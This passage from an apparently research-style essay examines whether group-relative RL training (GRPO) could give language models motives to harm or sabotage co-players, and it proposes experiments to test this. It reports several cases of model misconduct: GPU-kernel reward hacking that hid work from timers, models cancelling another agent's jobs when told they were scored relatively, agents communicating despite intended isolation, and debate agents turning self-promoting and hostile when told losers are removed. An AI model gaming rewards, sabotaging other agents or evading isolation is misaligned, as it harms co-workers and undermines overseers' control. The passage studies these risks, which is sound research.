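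MARSHAL's rewards are not entirely zero-sum, because a player that writes an invalid move receives a penalty of 10 and the game ends. If the program averaged rewards across both roles, as in the simple extension of GRPO that Yuan and colleagues describe before their own method, this penalty would lower the mean subtracted from the opponent's reward. A player could then raise its advantage by provoking an invalid move, even if its own reward stayed the same. Players have little opportunity to do this in tic-tac-toe, but they might in a game with open conversation. Comparing each player only with others in the same role removes this extra incentive.

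Separate baselines can't help when one side always wins. If the first player wins every game, its baseline reaches 1 and the second player's reaches −1, so both players' advantages are zero. Wang and colleagues observed this problem in conversational games. When training stalls, they raise the baseline for the most common result and lower it for rare ones, which deliberately breaks the independence condition. Suppose a player almost always wins, and the adjusted baseline is 0.9 for wins and −0.5 for draws. A win then has an advantage of 0.1 and a draw 0.5, so the update favors drawing over winning. In *Negotiation*, a four-billion-parameter model trained this way won an average of 32.35% of its games against three outside models, compared with 16.84% for SPIRAL and 20.73% for MARSHAL.

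### Teams with a shared reward

When all the agents in a team receive the same reward, as in *s³*, harming a teammate also lowers the harmer's reward. MARSHAL uses this arrangement for a small version of the cooperative card game Hanabi, in which both players receive a point for each card played successfully. Comparing teammates with one another doesn't create an incentive for sabotage here. Their average reward is r_i, so the formula becomes

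r_i − (n − 1)/(G − 1) × r_i = (G − n)/(G − 1) × r_i.

With eight teams of four, the factor is 28/31, or 0.90, so the update points in the same direction but is slightly shorter. If the group contains only one team, the factor is zero, because all the agents have the same reward and their advantages are all zero.

In *Dr. MAS*, Feng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) train teams of specialized agents to solve mathematics problems and search for information. All the agents on a team share one reward per attempt. The method calculates a separate mean and standard deviation for each agent, using only the steps in which that agent acts, rather than one pair for the whole group.

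An agent's mean can differ from the team's because some agents take part in only some attempts. Suppose a team succeeds in six of eight attempts, and a search agent acts once in each of four attempts, of which two succeed. The team's mean is 0.75 with a variance of 0.1875. The search agent's mean is 0.5 with a variance of 0.25. Feng and colleagues show that using the team's figures multiplies the average squared size of an agent's gradient by roughly

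(agent's variance + (agent's mean − team's mean)²)/(team's variance).

For the search agent, the factor is (0.25 + 0.0625)/0.1875 = 1.67. If the agent's rewards are normalized with its own mean and standard deviation, the factor is 1. The formula leaves out a correction for how rewards vary with the size of the gradient. They found that this correction was often much smaller in practice.

The researchers worried that a poorly matched baseline would cause sudden spikes in the gradient. Separate normalization largely eliminated these spikes. Compared with ordinary GRPO, the method improved average accuracy by 5.6% on mathematics and 15.2% on search. Since the agents share a reward, neither method rewards one agent for making another fail.

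### Scoring one answer in both roles

Another way to combine the two sides of a game leaves no training signal. Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, considered two-player zero-sum games in which a table gives the payoff for each pair of moves. Suppose the model writes one answer containing a strategy for each player, and the program scores that answer from both sides. If it earns r for the first player, it earns −r for the second, so the two rewards always sum to zero.

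The proof is short. A group of G answers produces 2G rewards, and each r has a matching −r. Their mean is exactly zero. After dividing by the standard deviation σ, the two advantages for an answer y are r/σ and −r/σ. Both multiply the same direction, so the answer contributes

(r/σ) ∇ log π(y) − (r/σ) ∇ log π(y) = 0.

This holds for every group, not just on average. If training includes a KL penalty, the penalty can still move the policy toward the reference model, but the game provides no training signal.

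The cancellation doesn't occur in ordinary self-play, where two players make separate moves. If the first player wins with y₁ against y₂, the update before subtracting any baseline is ∇ log π(y₁) − ∇ log π(y₂). The two gradients point in different directions, so training makes the winning moves more probable and the losing ones less probable. The cancellation also doesn't depend on subtracting the group's mean, because when one answer receives both r and −r, the two rewards already add up to zero.

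Nie and colleagues instead reward the answer for being close to a Nash equilibrium. They add up how much each player could gain by switching to its best reply, scale the total, and subtract it from 1. In matching pennies, one player wins if two coins match and the other wins if they differ. If the model proposes that both always show heads, the second player could turn a loss into a win by switching to tails, so the answer earns 0.5. If it proposes that both choose at random with equal probability, neither can gain by switching, so the answer earns 1.

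This turns the game into a question with a checker, like the one about the divisors of 360, so the samples are independent again. Training on games with two or three moves per player raised the success rate on unseen five-move games from 2% to an average of 37%. A game counted as solved if the best of four attempts was close enough to equilibrium. Supervised training on solutions from a conventional solver reached 61%.

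### Co-players by accident

Samples can also become co-players by accident if the software that runs them lets them share something. Suppose eight attempts at a programming task use the same directory. All eight would have succeeded, but one deletes a file that the others need, so the other seven fail. The successful attempt still earns 1, but its advantage rises from 0 to 0.875 because the mean has fallen to 0.125. Dividing by the standard deviation raises it to 2.65. Deleting the file didn't lower that attempt's own reward, so training would have favored the deletion even if it had lowered the other samples' rewards only slightly.

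Developers have practical reasons to prevent this kind of sharing. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes disposable reinforcement learning environments, each with its own copy of the files and tools its task needs. The system originally used one kind of software isolation for all of them, then moved some to small virtual machines. *Sandman* (2026), a report on a similar service, describes GRPO runs with eight samples per task. By default, the service reserves two virtual processors and eight gigabytes of memory for each environment and allows it no more, which makes it harder for one sample to slow another.

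No public report seems to document a sample harming others in its group through shared files or computing power. There are reports of models cheating on speed tests, in which a model writes a program for a graphics processor and earns a reward based on how much faster it runs than a reference program. *CUDA-L1* (2025) found that 82 of 250 generated programs moved work to a part of the processor that the timer didn't monitor. Other programs postponed the calculation or lowered parameter values to make the task quicker. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) lists six kinds of cheating, such as calling the existing program instead of writing a new one. All of these made a sample's own result look better without slowing down the reference program or another sample.

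The incentive would be different if the model could edit the reference program. Suppose a sample's program is as fast as the reference, which gives it a reward of 1. If the sample then makes the reference take twice as long, its reward rises to 2. This incentive can be explained without any relative comparison, because cheating raises the sample's own reward and the reference program receives no reward.

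If each of eight samples had its own copy of the reference, a sample that cheated by slowing its copy would have an advantage of 0.875. If they all shared one copy, slowing it would double every sample's reward and leave every advantage at zero. Any resulting reduction in the cheating sample's own reward would make its advantage negative. With a shared copy, comparing the samples would therefore remove an incentive to cheat, because the other samples would benefit just as much.

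## Whether relative scoring could leave a model with a motive to harm

In ordinary GRPO, a sample can't see the other samples in its group or affect their rewards, so training neither rewards nor penalizes a wish to harm them. A hostile tendency the model already had, perhaps from human writing, could therefore survive. *RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2026) found that when a model learns from its own current samples, training tends to pick solutions close to the starting model. The paper studied how well models keep their abilities, but a motive that doesn't affect the reward might persist for the same reason.

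### Four routes to a spiteful motive

Macé and colleagues describe four ways in which training could produce a spiteful motive. One is that spite works as a *commitment device*, because others give way to an agent if they expect it to fight no matter how much it loses. Suppose one agent proposes how to split 10 points, and a second agent can accept or leave both with nothing. If the second agent cares only about its own points, it will accept an offer of 2. If the proposer knows that the second agent will reject any offer below 5 to punish unfairness, it will offer 5. The vengeful agent then earns three more points without having to punish anyone.

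This route needs a co-player that can learn about the agent's motives and respond to them, which separate samples don't provide. It doesn't need relative scoring, because 5 points are better than 2 whatever the baseline, so comparing agents only with copies in other environments doesn't rule it out. Macé and colleagues add that training may never discourage excessive punishments. If all the agents cooperate because each would retaliate forever after a single betrayal, the retaliation never happens and so never reduces their reward.

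Language models can meet the requirement for responsive co-players. *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Segura et al., 2026) found that agents could steer how their opponents learned, including toward outcomes the agents could exploit. In *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference* (2026), agents trained against a mixture of co-players began episodes by trying to extort them, which led to more cooperation. With one of the two algorithms, some pairs later collapsed into mutual defection. These results show that agents can gain reward by pressuring co-players, but not that they valued harm for its own sake.

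Spite can also be a *direct proxy for reward*, when harming others raises an agent's score. This is true for agents compared with their own co-players if the harm exceeds the cost-harm threshold derived earlier. A model trained this way might come to value the harm itself instead of the advantage it brings. Zero-sum games create the same risk with any baseline, because a player gains reward when its opponents lose it.

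A model can also learn spite from human preferences, as in the earlier example of vengeful advice, or by imitation. Macé and colleagues give the example of a model learning from a person who often retaliates without benefiting from it.

The last route is a *generalization failure*, in which a model extends what it learned to situations where it doesn't apply. In *Narrow RL Induces Broad Behavior Changes in LLMs*, Jiao, Kozlowski and Evans trained a model to maximize its payoff in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma against a cooperative opponent. The model learned to defect, and it also became more selfish in other tests, such as dividing money with a stranger. This suggests that training on one game can shift a model's wider social preferences, although selfishness is different from wanting to harm others.

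Evidence on how far such effects spread is mixed. *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* (Betley, Warncke and colleagues, 2026) reports the effect in its title but explains only part of the mechanism. In *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting*, a model learned to cheat on its training tasks but did not become broadly misaligned.

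The table shows which routes each arrangement leaves open during this stage of training:

| Route | Separate samples, scored by a checker | Separate samples, scored by a reward model | Co-players, compared with separate copies | Co-players, compared with one another |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commitment device | Closed | Closed | Open if co-players respond | Open if co-players respond |
| Direct proxy for reward | Closed | Closed | Open only if the reward itself pays for harm | Open |
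| Human preferences | Closed | Open | Depends on the source of the reward | Depends on the source of the reward |
| Generalization failure | Open | Open | Open | Open |

### What Macé and colleagues recommend

Macé and colleagues suggest "selecting models based on absolute, rather than relative, performance" specifically in "environments where candidate models interact with one another". Eight separate attempts at the divisor question don't interact, so this advice is no reason to avoid GRPO for them. For agents that do interact, a baseline from separate copies serves the same purpose as absolute scoring.

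Their other suggestions address the remaining routes. Developers could reward agents for benefiting others, or search for situations that provoke conflict and penalize spiteful behavior in them. They could replace zero-sum games with tasks that teach the same skills, and remove games like Chicken, in which aggression by one player makes the other back down. They could also filter the data that models imitate and tell the people who provide demonstrations not to retaliate spitefully.

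These changes might lead other agents to offer the AI worse deals if they believed it to be less spiteful. Macé and colleagues expect this effect to be small, partly because other agents may know little about how a developer changed the AI's preferences. They think reducing spite is moderately more likely to help than to do harm.

The order of training may matter too. If motives formed early tend to last, a model that learned spite in competitive games could keep it through later GRPO training on mathematics. Otherwise, the model's motives would depend more on the final training objective and the kinds of solution that neural networks favor. Macé and colleagues don't know which is closer to the truth, so they can't promise that changing the training signal would change a misaligned model's eventual goals.

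### A model that knows how it is graded

A language model can learn about GRPO from its training data and infer that training will compare its answer with other samples from the same weights. It might then come to see itself as a competitor, even though it can't interact with those samples. This concern is reasonable because models do respond to descriptions of their incentives.

Kanchi (2026), in *Permitted but Unauthorized*, had two copies of a model each prepare a software release on a shared system. Each copy could cancel the other's jobs, but its instructions assigned it only its own release. The prompt said that its reward depended either on its own score or on the difference between the two scores. The table shows how many of 52 episodes included interference when the prompt listed it among the possible actions:

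| Stated reward | Did the prompt give the action's effect? | GLM-5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | DeepSeek V3.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own score | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Own score | Yes | 0 | 3 | 6 |
| Difference between scores | No | 6 | 20 | 3 |
| Difference between scores | Yes | 18 | 52 | 48 |

No model interfered when the prompt didn't list the action, even though the tool was still available. Two newer models, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5, never interfered in 100 episodes across this setting and a similar one. The agent that started behind never finished its own release, so Kanchi couldn't measure whether interfering reduced its performance on its own task. The experiment therefore shows that a stated relative reward can prompt harm without further training, but not that the models would accept a loss to cause it.

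Knowing that the others are copies could also make a model more cooperative. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) told nine models how similar they were to their partner in a Prisoner's Dilemma. Six always defected at 0% similarity and always cooperated at 100%, mostly explaining the choice as best for themselves. GPT 5.4 mini always defected, and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated most at 80% similarity but never at 100%. Cooperation was also harder to achieve with more than two players, and a GRPO group usually has more than two samples.

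The main reply to the concern is that a wish to harm sibling samples does not change the reward. Suppose 20% of a model's solutions to a problem include the thought "I must beat the other samples", and half of the solutions are correct whether or not they include it. Solutions with the thought then have an average advantage of zero, so on average training does not change how common the thought is.

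But the thought could affect the model's own work. If it leads the model to check its steps and raises the success rate of those solutions to 60%, the mean reward becomes 0.2 × 0.6 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.52. Solutions with the thought then have an average advantage of 0.08, compared with −0.02 for the rest, and training makes the thought more common. Training with a critic's baseline would also make it more common, because the thought raises the sample's own reward. A plain reminder to check the steps could be reinforced just as much, so the effect doesn't require rivalry, but training might reinforce rivalry if that is the thought the model happens to have.

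The reply also can't rule out a rivalry the model already had, or one that becomes harmful later, when the model works alongside other agents. And it assumes that the samples are separate. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes agents that found ways to communicate even though the company meant to isolate them. They mostly cooperated, and OpenAI believes the communication began as a generalization from multi-agent training. Some also kept trying to satisfy a grading rule that the company wasn't using, which suggests that a model's mistaken beliefs about its grading can affect its behavior.

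### Envy and rivalry in finished models

Several researchers have looked for competitive tendencies in models that had already completed training. *neuralFOMO* tested eight models in a game with three turns. In each conversation, a model chose how many points it and another model would receive, then could change its choice after learning whether it was ahead and again after seeing the other model's supposed choice. The researchers ran 896 conversations for each of three sets of payoffs, including this one:

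| Option | Points for the model | Points for the other model |
|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7 |
| B | 4 | 2 |
| C | 1 | −1 |
| D | −3 | −5 |

We can't infer a model's motive from the points alone. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3 chose B in every turn, which gave them one point less than A and the other model five points less. That fits the behavioral definition of spite, but they justified the choice as benefiting both sides. Mistral Small 3.2 also reliably chose B, citing fairness, and the researchers classed it as consistently cooperative.

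The researchers also adapted questionnaires about human envy. When asked about rivals outperforming them, the models gave average distress ratings between 4.73 and 6.73 on a seven-point scale. Gemini 2.0 Flash called the idea of a more intelligent rival "infuriating". But a model may write what a person would say, and the researchers acknowledge that models may report emotions they don't have.

Ma, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *The Hunger Game Debate*, studied competition in group discussions. In the main experiment, Gemini 2.5 Pro, o3, Grok-4 and Claude Opus 4 worked on the same task over several rounds and could read one another's proposals. In the competitive version, the prompt said that only one agent could win and that the loser would be "removed from the platform". Another language model scored the proposals for flattery, inflammatory language, exaggerated claims about the agent's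 own work and personal attacks. The table gives the combined scores for four agents:

| Task | Ordinary debate | Competitive debate | Competitive debate with a fair judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions with a known answer | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.08 |
| Open research questions | 0.25 | 1.15 | 0.55 |
| Persuasive essays | 0.27 | 1.18 | 0.71 |

Competition also reduced accuracy on the questions with known answers from 0.24 to 0.20 and the factuality of the essays from 0.50 to 0.26. The fair judge commented on the quality of each proposal after every round, which made the agents less competitive but reduced accuracy further, to 0.10. Exaggerated claims were the most common competitive behavior, ahead of inflammatory language and personal attacks. Much of the increase was therefore self-promotion, which is different from accepting a loss to harm a rival.

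Ma and colleagues then asked the agents to explain their behavior, telling each one separately that it had won and that it had lost. o3 attributed its excessive competitiveness to itself in 61.4% of cases when told it had won, but attributed it to the rules in 86.0% of cases when told it had lost. Because its explanation changed with the announced result, these answers are weak evidence about why it competed.

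Neither study can show that group-relative training caused the behavior. *neuralFOMO* notes that differences in pretraining data, human feedback and reinforcement learning complicate comparisons between finished models. In the debates, the rivalry came from the prompt. A model never trained with GRPO could respond the same way, because human writing contains many examples of envy and ruthless competition. To isolate the effect of the training signal, researchers would have to start with one model and change only how they calculate its advantages.

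### An experiment that could isolate the cause

No published study seems to have made this comparison and then tested whether a model would give up reward to harm someone. The closest is by Gao and colleagues, who trained a nine-billion-parameter model using the same rewards but different ways of assigning credit. In one experiment, they rewarded groups of answers for matching the distribution of human opinions on survey questions. With two samples per question, the model trained with GRPO converged on the majority answer, and its squared error rose from 0.20 before training to 0.49. A method that credited each answer with its effect on the whole group's reward reduced the error to 0.08. The experiment measured the model's survey answers and did not test for harm.

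Other studies changed the reward itself. *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) used a multi-agent version of GRPO to train agents in games where individual and shared interests conflict. Agents rewarded for the sum of both players' scores cooperated, while agents trained without this reward tried to exploit others. *Playing social deduction games with reinforcement fine-tuned large language models* (2026) also found that the effect of training on social behavior depended on the reward.

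A direct test could use the earlier game in which four agents share an environment and one can pay 0.1 to reduce another's reward by 0.5. Researchers would train copies of one starting model in three ways:

| Training run | Agents in the baseline | Change in the attacker's reward | Average change in its advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-player baseline | The three co-players | −0.1 | +0.067 |
| Separate baseline | The same seat in three other environments | −0.1 | −0.1 |
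| Profitable attack | The same seat in three other environments | +0.1 | +0.1 |

The first two runs have identical rewards and differ only in the baseline. Training should make attacks more common in the first and rarer in the second. In the third, the attacker also takes 0.2 for itself, so attacks become common for a selfish reason. This run is needed because a model that has practiced attacking might continue out of habit. The starting model would have to attack occasionally, or none of the runs could reinforce attacking. The prompts should not mention rankings.

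After training, the researchers would test all three models and the original in unfamiliar situations where a model loses points by harming others. Each encounter should be anonymous and happen only once, to rule out deterrence. If a model harms others only when a ranking is at stake, it has probably learned to pursue relative standing. If it also gives up points to harm an outsider when there is no ranking, a spiteful motive becomes more plausible, especially if the harmful action is unlike the one in training. If models show more of this behavior after the first run than after the third, that would suggest that the comparison with co-players had an effect beyond practice in attacking.

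The same tests could help answer the question for ordinary GRPO. Researchers would train two more copies on mathematics problems, one with a group baseline and one with a critic, then repeat both runs with a prompt explaining how the program calculates advantages. If a wish to harm siblings never affects the reward, the group baseline should not make a model more likely to harm siblings at a loss to itself. If such harm became more common only in the runs with the explanation, the likely cause would be the model's knowledge of how it is graded.
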